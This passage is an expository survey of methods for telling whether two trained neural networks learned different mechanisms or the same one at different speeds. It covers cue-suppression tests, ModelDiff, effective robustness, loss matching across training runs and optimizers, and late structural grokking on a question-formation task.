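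Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured dependence by suppressing one cue at a time. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and edited them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
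- To suppress texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of the icons that Geirhos and colleagues had used, which might have drawn attention to shape. The table gives accuracy on the edited images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions.

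| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed fine texture, but only 28% when the shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like a bias towards texture. Elephant skin in a cue-conflict image, for example, can include wrinkles and pieces of contour as well as texture. Their result doesn't show that the network relies on overall outlines, because the 3 × 3 shuffle reduced its accuracy about as much as the smoothing did.

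Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. The lines lower the score a lot, but the loss of local arrangement lowers it much more.

The 28% figure for local shape includes only answers where the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. Accepting the network's top answer at any probability raises the figure to 36%, so some of the apparent failures were correct answers given with low confidence.

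The two ResNet-50s differ only in how they were trained, so they are a natural pair for testing whether networks learned different solutions or the same one at different speeds. The modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy remaining after the 6 × 6 shuffle. But it also used 600 epochs instead of 100 and reached 80.4% on ImageNet instead of 74.2%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the basic recipe would become equally robust if it reached the same accuracy.

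Suppression can also miss differences between networks. Suppose a second imaginary network gives 2 points for texture and 3 for shape. Like the first one, it loses nothing when either cue is removed, so suppression can't tell the two apart. The cue-conflict test can, giving them scores of 0% and 100%. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks differ should therefore run both tests.

### Did each edit remove the same amount?

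The damage from two different edits is also hard to compare. If shuffling hurts a network more than smoothing does, the network may depend more on shape, or the shuffle may have destroyed more of the information that identifies the object. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to put the edits on a common scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

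They describe every image with fixed, hand-designed features and find the directions that best separate the 16 categories of unedited photographs. J is the spread between categories along these directions, divided by the spread within categories. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean

If an edit halves J, its SDI is 0.5. Researchers can then compare a shape edit and a texture edit with the same SDI, much as loss matching compares two training runs at the same loss.

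At similar SDI, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the image edits. They replaced shuffling with smooth warping, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur, which removes more of the shape. Burgert and colleagues had scored the blur at 0.66 and the edge-preserving filter at 0.80 on a 0-to-1 measure of preserved shape. Even at representative settings not matched by SDI, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The new edits may therefore explain much of the reversal.

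*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) uses striped squares and dotted circles instead of natural images, so that either shape or texture alone is enough to solve the training task. When the pairing was swapped, the trained networks followed texture, and they did better with only texture than with only shape. Kayyam attributes the bias to CNN architecture, but a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, also favored texture over shape, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Hermann and colleagues had also found that, on images of large letters made of small letters, CNNs learn to classify by the large letter ("shape") at least as accurately as by the small ones ("texture").

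Whether a standard CNN relies more on shape or on texture depends on how the experimenter defines and removes each cue. Comparing two networks is easier because both receive the same edited images. If one loses 20% of its accuracy when the images are blurred and the other loses 5%, the difference comes from the networks.

### Finding a difference without guessing it first

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) starts from the training data instead of a suspected cue. If two networks use different cues to recognise the same picture, they should have learned those cues from different training examples. For example, a network that recognises a cat by its fur depends on training pictures with similar fur, while one that recognises it by its pose depends on pictures of cats in similar poses.

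ModelDiff compares two training recipes rather than two networks. A recipe includes random choices, so each seed produces its own network, and two networks from the same recipe may differ by chance, as the 100 BERT models did. Averaging over many networks from each recipe isolates the effect of the recipe.

The goal is a distinguishing transformation, an edit F that changes the predictions of one recipe's networks but not the other's. Let L₁(x, y) and L₂(x, y) measure how strongly networks from recipes 1 and 2 favour label y for image x. For some label y, F must satisfy

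average of [L₁(F(x), y) − L₁(x, y)] ≥ ε

average of [L₂(F(x), y) − L₂(x, y)] ≤ δ

where ε is large, δ is small, and the averages run over images and over the randomness in training. Shah and colleagues add that the edit should involve a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to people. Otherwise, an imperceptible pattern designed to fool one set of networks would qualify.

The search for such an edit has four steps.

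**Datamodels.** For each recipe, Shah and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the training set and record their outputs on a test image x. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the subset:

output on x ≈ the sum of θᵢ over all training images i in the subset

The list of weights θ is the datamodel of x. A large positive θᵢ means that training on image i makes networks more confident in the correct label for x. Neurons differ between networks, but both recipes use the same training images, so researchers can compare their datamodels weight by weight.

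**Residuals.** They scale both datamodels of x to length 1 and subtract from the first whatever it shares with the second:

residual = θ⁽¹⁾ − (θ⁽¹⁾ · θ⁽²⁾) θ⁽²⁾

Suppose x shows a spider on a web, and there are only two training images, one of a web and one of a spider on bark. If recipe 1 has the weights (0.8, 0.6) and recipe 2 has (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6. The residual is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0), which is recipe 1's dependence on the web.

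**Principal components.** Each test image has its own residual. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these residuals vary most, and each direction u is a weighted combination of training images. To check that u matters for recipe 1 and not for recipe 2, Shah and colleagues compute

Δ(u) = ‖Θ⁽¹⁾u‖² − ‖Θ⁽²⁾u‖²

where Θ⁽¹⁾ and Θ⁽²⁾ are tables with one datamodel per row. They prove that if the linear formula were exact, reweighting the training set along u would change recipe 1's outputs by Δ(u) more than recipe 2's, on average.

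**Editing images.** The method picks out the test images whose residuals align best with u, and a person guesses what they have in common. If they all show spiders on webs, the person adds a web to other test images and measures how much each recipe's confidence in "spider" changes. The result can prove the guess wrong. An image-and-text model such as CLIP can also propose the guess. For one group of bird pictures, it suggested the words "yellow", "canary" and "lemon".

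### Three pairs of training recipes

Shah and colleagues applied this method to three common choices in training.

The first choice was data augmentation, which here means randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. The comparison used ResNet-18 networks trained with and without it on Living17, a set of animal pictures from ImageNet.

They also compared ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds with ones that had first trained on ImageNet. Waterbirds tests whether a network can tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In the training set the background nearly always matches the bird, so a network can classify most training images by the background alone.

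The last comparison was between two settings of the update rule on CIFAR-10. One used a large learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.1 with batches of 256 images, which makes the updates noisy. The other used a learning rate of 0.02 with batches of 1,024, which makes them less noisy.

The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the average confidence in a label. Test accuracies are in brackets.

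| Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Edit and label | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (89%) | No augmentation (81%) | Spider web, "spider" | +15 | +1 |
| Augmentation (89%) | No augmentation (81%) | Yellow polka dots, "salamander" | +14 | +2 |
| Pre-trained (89.1%) | From scratch (63.9%) | Yellow patch, "landbird" | −4 | +12 |
| Pre-trained (89.1%) | From scratch (63.9%) | Human face, "landbird" | +4 | −1 |
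| Noisy updates (93%) | Smoother updates (89%) | Two rectangles, "truck" | +2 | +7 |
| Noisy updates (93%) | Smoother updates (89%) | Black-and-white patch, "dog" | +9 | +14 |

The effect sizes depend on how strong the edit is. With a web at 30% opacity, for example, the effect was 11 points with augmentation and 1 point without it. In every case, the gap between the recipes widened as the edit became stronger.

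The augmentation results fit those of Hermann and colleagues, who found that random cropping makes networks more biased towards texture. A crop often cuts off part of an animal's outline but leaves its surface pattern visible. On Waterbirds, the method found yellow plumage and human faces, although the task's designers had planted neither as a shortcut. A test that only swapped backgrounds between land and water could have missed the yellow cue.

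However, the two recipes differ in accuracy in all three comparisons. In the augmentation study, the networks trained with augmentation reached 89% and the others 81%, so the two groups may have learned different mechanisms, or one may simply have progressed further. The more accurate networks may have learned more about everything associated with spiders, including webs. If they also ignored webs when they were at 81%, the two groups could differ only in how far they had progressed toward the same solution.

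The Waterbirds results rule out a simple version of this explanation, in which one group of networks is more sensitive to every cue. The networks trained from scratch responded more to yellow, and the pre-trained ones responded more to faces. But networks following the same learning path at different speeds could still produce this pattern if they first rely on a simple cue such as colour and later replace it with others.

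Shah and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only test images on which the two recipes' predictions agreed, and found similar directions. So the recipes rely on different training images even when their predictions match. This is better evidence of different mechanisms than the accuracy gap is, but the analysis compares only finished networks, and two checkpoints from one run could also make the same prediction for different reasons.

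ModelDiff could provide a better control, because its definition of a recipe includes when to stop training. One recipe could be "train with augmentation and stop at 81% accuracy", and the other "train without augmentation to the end". If the web still raised confidence in "spider" by far more under the first recipe, the higher final accuracy could not be the reason. The test would need many new training runs, although Shah and colleagues got similar datamodels using only a tenth of the networks they had trained.

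Even then, the averages would not show what individual networks do. An average rise of 15 points could mean that every network relies on webs a little, or that a quarter of them gain 60 points and the rest gain nothing. To tell these apart, one would have to measure the edit's effect on each network separately and look at the spread between seeds.

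## Comparing models at equal loss or equal accuracy

Accuracy gaps complicate tests outside the training distribution, as they do the ModelDiff comparisons, because networks that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on unusual data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to measure how closely the two accuracies are related.

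### A line that most models follow

One of the OOD test sets Miller and colleagues used was CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible. Models score lower on it than on the original test set, but by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues plotted the two accuracies against each other for 1,060 models, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit). They found similar lines for photographs with artificial fog (0.990) and for satellite images from later years (0.984).

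The line is straight only when accuracy is plotted on a probit scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so an improvement from 84% to 98% covers about the same distance on this scale as one from 50% to 84%.

A simple model shows why this scale might suit the data. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), which depends on the ratio of signal to noise. If the new data multiply the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, every such classifier satisfies

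Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

Miller and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately if the centres also move in a random direction, as long as the data have many dimensions.

They also tested networks after every epoch and found that training moves a network along the line (R² = 0.99). Using less training data or changing the network's size didn't move it off the line. So if a changed run has higher OOD accuracy than the baseline at the same step, it may only have moved further along the same line.

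But two models on the same line can work very differently. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fall on the same lines as convolutional networks on several of these test sets. When almost every kind of model falls on the same line, equal OOD accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism.

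### Distance above the line

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted β with the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale much as the probit does. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, they obtained

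logit(β(x)) = 0.8318 × logit(x) − 0.4736

This formula predicts 66.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a network with 80% on CIFAR-10, and 79.5% for one with 90%. Two networks with these scores both have an effective robustness of zero, even though the second is 13 points better on CIFAR-10.1. A third network with 80% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-10.1 is less accurate than the second on both sets, but its effective robustness is 4.6 points.

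For some kinds of new data, the accuracies don't fall on a line. The OOD test set in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, comes from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on that hospital's images. The 100 BERT models showed the same pattern on HANS. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a loose fit (R² = 0.44). R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels varied together in the same way.

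Effective robustness can also differ between models that learned the same solution. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1, exactly as the line predicts. If each of its answers then has a 50% chance of being replaced with a random guess among the ten classes, the accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. The line predicts 40.4% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 52.5% on CIFAR-10, so the effective robustness rises from zero to 8.5 points although the trained network hasn't changed. Miller and colleagues point out this problem, which arises because mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight line on the ordinary scale but not on the stretched one.

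Pre-training a network on other data can also move it off the line. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose and then faded, even though both accuracies were still rising. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. So midway through fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks had pairs of accuracies that the others didn't pass through, which a difference in speed alone can't explain.

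Their predictions at the peak were also unusual. Every ordinary ImageNet model misclassified a shared set of images that made up 4.8% of the test set, but the best pre-trained network got 237 of these right, about a tenth.

Whether the difference lasted depended on the test set. After fine-tuning, one network was on the line for ImageNetV2, a recreation of the ImageNet test set, but still above it for ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. A researcher who used only ImageNetV2 would have concluded that the effect of pre-training had disappeared.

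Later work tracked OOD performance without measuring how far models were from the line relating it to in-domain performance. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that in-domain and OOD performance both declined slightly after fine-tuning had converged. The models may have moved slightly back down the line, so these declines aren't evidence that they lost effective robustness.

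### Matching two runs by loss

For language models, researchers often align runs by loss instead of accuracy. The loss changes smoothly, whereas a small model's accuracy on a benchmark can stay near chance for most of training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one held-out set of texts that neither run trains on, and compute the loss on it in the same way for both.
2. Save checkpoints often and record the held-out loss at each.
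3. Pick a loss that both runs reach, and interpolate between checkpoints to find the step at which each run reaches it.
4. Compare a second measurement at those steps, such as accuracy on a diagnostic set.
5. Repeat this at several losses and with several seeds. Match each seed separately before averaging.

The numbers below are invented. Each run is a language model, and the diagnostic set tests a rule of grammar.

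| Run | Step | Held-out loss | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8,000 | 3.20 | 60% |
| Baseline | 10,000 | 3.10 | 66% |
| Baseline | 12,000 | 3.00 | 70% |
| Curriculum C | 8,000 | 3.05 | 68% |
| Curriculum D | 8,000 | 3.05 | 77% |

At step 8,000, curriculum C is 8 points ahead of the baseline in diagnostic accuracy, and curriculum D is 17 points ahead. Both have a loss of 3.05. The baseline reaches that loss at about step 11,000, halfway between its last two checkpoints, where its diagnostic accuracy is about 68%. C has no lead at equal loss, so faster progress can explain all of its 8 points. D still leads by 9 points, so faster progress explains only 8 of its 17.

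The remaining 9 points have to be larger than the measurement error. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and each recipe has five seeds, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/5 + 2²/5), or about 1.3 points. An error in the loss matters less. An error of 0.01 would shift the matched accuracy by only 0.4 points, because accuracy rises by 4 points between the last two baseline checkpoints while the loss falls by 0.10.

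Comparing the runs at other loss levels shows whether the difference lasts. If D's lead shrinks to 5 points at a loss of 2.90 and to zero at 2.75, the curriculum taught the rule earlier relative to everything else, but the baseline caught up, and the two runs may have reached the same solution. A lead that stays at 9 points is better evidence that they reached different ones.

### The step-equivalent of a loss

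Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, express a loss as an amount of baseline training. The step-equivalent of a loss ℓ is the number of steps after which the baseline reaches ℓ. To calculate it, they record the baseline's held-out loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the step and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives

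step-equivalent of ℓ = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is the step-equivalent of the model's loss divided by the step-equivalent of the baseline's final loss. A model with a ratio of 0.8 has the same loss as the baseline had after 80% of its training.

Raw differences in loss can't be compared this way across datasets. If s₀ is negligible, a 1% lower loss corresponds to about 11% more steps when α = 0.1 and about 22% more when α = 0.05.

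If a training change affects only the speed of learning, step-equivalents from different held-out sets should agree, because one time-alignment function has to fit them all. They should disagree for the small models that Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories with some topics left out. One model saw stories about alien encounters but none about deadlines, and its compute ratio was 0.99 on alien encounters and 0.65 on deadlines. The baseline is never 99% finished on the first topic while 65% finished on the second, so stopping it early can't reproduce this model.

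The curve has no lower limit, so it also gives a finite step-equivalent for losses the baseline never reached, but step-equivalents beyond the baseline's last checkpoint are extrapolations.

### Pitfalls of loss matching

Training loss is a poor guide under a curriculum because the training data keep changing. When a run moves from easy to hard texts, its training loss can rise even as the model improves on every kind of text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) found large spikes in training loss when it sorted examples by influence, but curricula with worse spikes did not gain significantly less on benchmarks.

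The formula for the loss can change as well. *Kairos* (2026) describes a run whose training objective changed in stages. Average losses near the end of the three stages were 1.485, 2.007 and 1.555. The rise in the second stage may come from the new objective, so we can't tell from these losses whether the model got worse. Comparing two runs therefore requires evaluating both on the same held-out data with the same objective at every checkpoint.

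Validation loss can also fall and then rise. In *MiniGPT* (2026), a small model trained on Shakespeare reached its lowest validation loss, 1.478, at step 1,750. By step 5,000, validation loss had risen to 1.706, while training loss had fallen from 1.099 to 0.611. A validation loss of 1.6 occurs twice, once while the model is still improving and once after it starts to overfit. A comparison at equal validation loss should use only checkpoints from the falling part of the curve, or also compare loss on a fixed sample of training data to tell the two points apart.

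Learning-rate decay causes a less visible problem. Most training recipes shrink the updates towards the end, which usually lowers the loss quickly. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't gone through this decay, so it may differ from the final model of a shorter run with the same loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used mid-run checkpoints as stand-ins for shorter runs because training thousands of models separately would have taken too much compute. Training at a constant learning rate and adding a short decay to each checkpoint that will be compared makes the comparison fairer, and takes less compute than separate runs.

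Curricula make this worse because if the best texts come last, they arrive when the updates are smallest, and the model learns less from them. *Puro-2B* (2026) deals with this by continuing at a constant learning rate and averaging the weights of six late checkpoints. If a curriculum run ends this way and its baseline ends with an ordinary learning-rate decay, the two runs differ in learning-rate schedule and weight averaging as well as data order.

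An average loss can hide opposite changes. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) trained models on the same warm-up data in three orders and measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss.

| Order of the warm-up data | Overall perplexity | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-to-matching | 7.669 | 41.42 |
| Interleaved | 7.687 | 41.37 |
| Matching-to-joint | 7.702 | 41.28 |

The order that is best overall is the worst on web text. The differences are below half a percent, so confirming them would take several seeds, but they show how two runs could have the same average loss and still differ on every kind of text. Reporting the loss separately for each kind would reveal such differences.

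### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Even a perfect match in loss may not be enough to show that two models learned the same solution. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) created artificial languages in which they could calculate the true probability of every word, and therefore the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in masked words until the loss was close to that minimum. They then tested how useful the models' representations were by training a linear classifier on them for a new task, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

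They produced models with nearly equal loss in three ways: training after the loss had levelled off, using larger models, and changing the training algorithm. Using larger models raised accuracy on the new tasks by 2.0 to 6.9 points. One change to the algorithm added an objective designed to worsen performance on new tasks without raising the loss. They also tested a hypothetical model, a lookup table that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities.

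| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best loss but the worst results, so the ordinary model's representations must contain something useful beyond its predictions.

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness. Imagine the loss as a landscape over the network's weights, with many minima at the same height. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(H) adds up how sharply the landscape curves upwards in all directions. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch still pushes the weights around at a minimum. Liu and colleagues show that the covariance of these pushes equals H, which makes them strongest where the landscape is steepest.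 Over many small updates, the weights drift along the set of minima towards flatter ones:

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr(H)

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along the set of minima.

The measurements fit this account. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model with the spoiling objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As Liu and colleagues increased model size, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This is only a correlation. Also, the proof covers plain gradient descent with very small updates, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated update rule.

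In a smaller example, a network learns to fill in one masked bracket in a string of balanced brackets. It can do this with two neurons that count the excess of left or right brackets among the visible ones. It can also use many neurons with random weights and adjust their outputs until every answer is right. Both solutions have zero loss, but only the counting neurons directly measure the imbalance in an arbitrary string of brackets, as the new task requires. The random neurons partly cancel one another's outputs, which makes their solution sharper. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to the new task with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

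Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, generalise the idea. Their criterion for how well a checkpoint will adapt to m new examples is approximately

m × (lowest loss on the new task near the checkpoint) + λ × ln m

where lower is better. The number λ is lower when a larger share of nearby weight settings works about as well. If two checkpoints have the same loss in the first term, the one with the lower λ should adapt better. The new task is usually unknown in advance, so Munn and Wei estimate the criterion from the original training data. Networks with lower values did better after fine-tuning. But adapting easily and using a particular mechanism are different properties, and λ measures only the first directly.

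### Different sizes and architectures at equal loss

Ordinary language models of different sizes look much more alike at equal loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models all trained on the same data, on 74 multiple-choice tasks. The six model sizes ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

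Larger models had higher average accuracy after the same number of training steps. For the same amount of computation, smaller models were generally more accurate, except for the smallest. But the curves of accuracy against validation perplexity largely overlapped across model sizes, and models with the same perplexity tended to be learning the same words. By these measures, a larger model mainly follows the same course of learning in fewer steps and continues further along it.

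The overlap wasn't complete. Xia and colleagues generated texts that the 125-million-parameter model found likely and the 30-billion-parameter model found unlikely, which turned out grammatical but made little sense. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting them, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. The smallest model might never leave an early stage that the larger one passes through. But perplexity on these texts followed validation perplexity less closely than perplexity on other texts did, so they conclude that models with equal perplexity are not entirely identical. They also warn that an average over tasks might hide differences on individual ones.

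These findings don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. The OPT models were still improving, so their loss was a good measure of their progress. Liu and colleagues studied models near the minimum, where their losses were almost the same, and deliberately made some of them worse. They also tested what a classifier could extract from the representations, while Xia and colleagues tested the models' own answers.

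Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended the comparison to different architectures. They plotted loss on one dataset against loss on another for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training data shifted these curves substantially, while changing the architecture, model size or learning-rate schedule had little effect. They conclude that two models with similar training losses on the same data will do similarly well on other tasks.

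Their own results include some exceptions. The pairs below were trained on about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Llama is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, while Mamba processes text through a running internal state.

| Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Average loss on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
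| Llama, 417 million parameters | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 368 million parameters | 2.98 | 4.15 | 4.18 |
| Llama, 365 million parameters | 2.98 | 3.98 | 4.36 |

At both sizes, Mamba is worse on The Pile (a mixed collection of texts) and better on the test tasks. A model that was simply further along should be better on both. The gap on the test tasks is about half as large as the difference between the two Llama models, so it isn't negligible. But it almost disappears for the larger pair when the models train on The Pile instead (4.70 and 4.68). Mayilvahanan and colleagues also don't report how much the results for these pairs vary between seeds. The result suggests a modest difference between the architectures that depends on the training data.

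The study provides little evidence about update rules or curricula. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two update rules, Adam and AdamW, but left out the Adam runs because most of them failed to converge. They did not vary the order of the data.

### Update rules compared at equal loss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, designed an update rule to reach a different solution at the same loss. Training data for language models come from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. A model can have a low average loss even if the best weights for code are far from the best weights for mathematics. The rule searches for weights close to the best ones for every source.

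Ordinary training computes the gradients of several small batches at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus makes a temporary copy of the model and updates it after each small batch, so later gradients are computed at the updated weights. It then passes the copy's total movement to an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, which updates the real model. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure favours weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions.

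They also give a reason to expect better results on new tasks. If the loss of every task is a quadratic bowl with the same curvature a, and the training sources and the new task are random draws from the same distribution, then

expected loss on a new task = expected training loss + (a/K)σ²

where K is the number of sources and σ² measures how far apart their best weights are. Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore differ on new tasks if their σ² differs.

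The table compares finished models, which avoids the problem of unfinished learning-rate decay.

| Model | Pre-training loss | OOD loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, AdamW | 1.826 | 1.433 | 21.9% |
| 1 billion parameters, Nexus | 1.826 | 1.428 | 23.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, AdamW | 1.606 | 1.302 | 37.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, Nexus | 1.602 | 1.290 | 40.3% |

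The larger Nexus model improved most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.8% to 29.6%.

The 0.004 difference in loss between the larger models is too small to explain much of the accuracy gain from Nexus. Muon, a newer update rule, lowered the loss by 0.029 compared with AdamW and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. As a rough estimate, a reduction of 0.004 would then raise accuracy by about 0.3 points, a tenth of the Nexus gain.

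Varying the strength of the method gives better evidence. As Chen and colleagues raised the size of the temporary updates from 0.01 to 0.10, pre-training loss rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602, while average accuracy improved from 38.2% to 40.2%. Faster progress should have improved both. At 0.40, the loss rose to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%.

These results are evidence against a pure speed effect, but they don't show that Nexus models solve problems by a different method. On GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, the Nexus model solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved, along with others. An AdamW model with more mathematical training would probably show the same pattern, so Nexus may have strengthened the same mechanism instead of replacing it.

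For small models, benchmark accuracy may be too noisy to use as the second measurement. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million parameters, one trained with Muon and one with AdamW. Their validation losses differed by 0.017, but their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%. Models of this size score close to chance on several of these tasks, so similar scores are weak evidence that the two models learned the same thing.

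Further training can reveal differences between models that benchmark scores do not. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) trained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned the recipes so that their benchmark scores were similar. Each model then did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer that had trained it. Fine-tuning the Adam model with Muon instead of Adam raised its final loss by 0.009. If the models had differed only in how far along they were, the same optimizer might have suited both. The models must differ in some way that affects how they learn, but they could differ only in how their weights are scaled, and process text the same way.

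Muon's advantage also changes with the stage of training. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), models trained with Muon were clearly ahead of AdamW models before fine-tuning, but about level with them after fine-tuning on mathematics and code. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measured how much 60-million-parameter models forgot while learning to solve mathematics problems. Muon models had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after pre-training on 1.2 billion tokens, but AdamW models had the better one from 19.2 billion tokens onwards. These models were compared at equal amounts of data, so a difference in speed could produce the reversal if Muon models are further along at each amount and forgetting gets worse late in pre-training with either optimizer. Comparing the models at several matched levels of pre-training loss would test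 that explanation.

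## A grammar rule learned after the training loss has flattened

Matching two runs by loss works only while the loss is still falling. In question formation, a small artificial grammar task, a transformer's loss levels off early, but the network may switch from one grammar rule to another long afterwards.

### Two rules for one question

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) introduced the version of the task that most later studies use. The network reads a statement and turns it into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

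| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the first statement, "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules produce the same question. In the second, the embedded clause "who doesn't sing" comes between the subject and its verb, so the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the linear rule produces an ungrammatical question.

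The training set has 50,000 questions, all of which fit both rules, and 50,000 statements that the network only has to copy. Some of the statements have an embedded clause after the subject, so the network has seen such sentences but never had to turn one into a question. The diagnostic set has 10,000 questions made from sentences of this kind.

Researchers usually score a network by the share of its questions that start with the right auxiliary, because the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained often got the rest of the question wrong. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. In this first study, one type of recurrent network scored anywhere from 17% to 90% depending on the seed.

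### The late switch

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues argue that such results came from stopping training too early. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average diagnostic accuracy was below 40% when in-distribution accuracy stopped improving, which is when earlier studies ended training. By the end of the run, average diagnostic accuracy was nearly 90%. They call this structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, the late improvement is on new data from the same distribution, long after the network has memorised its training data.

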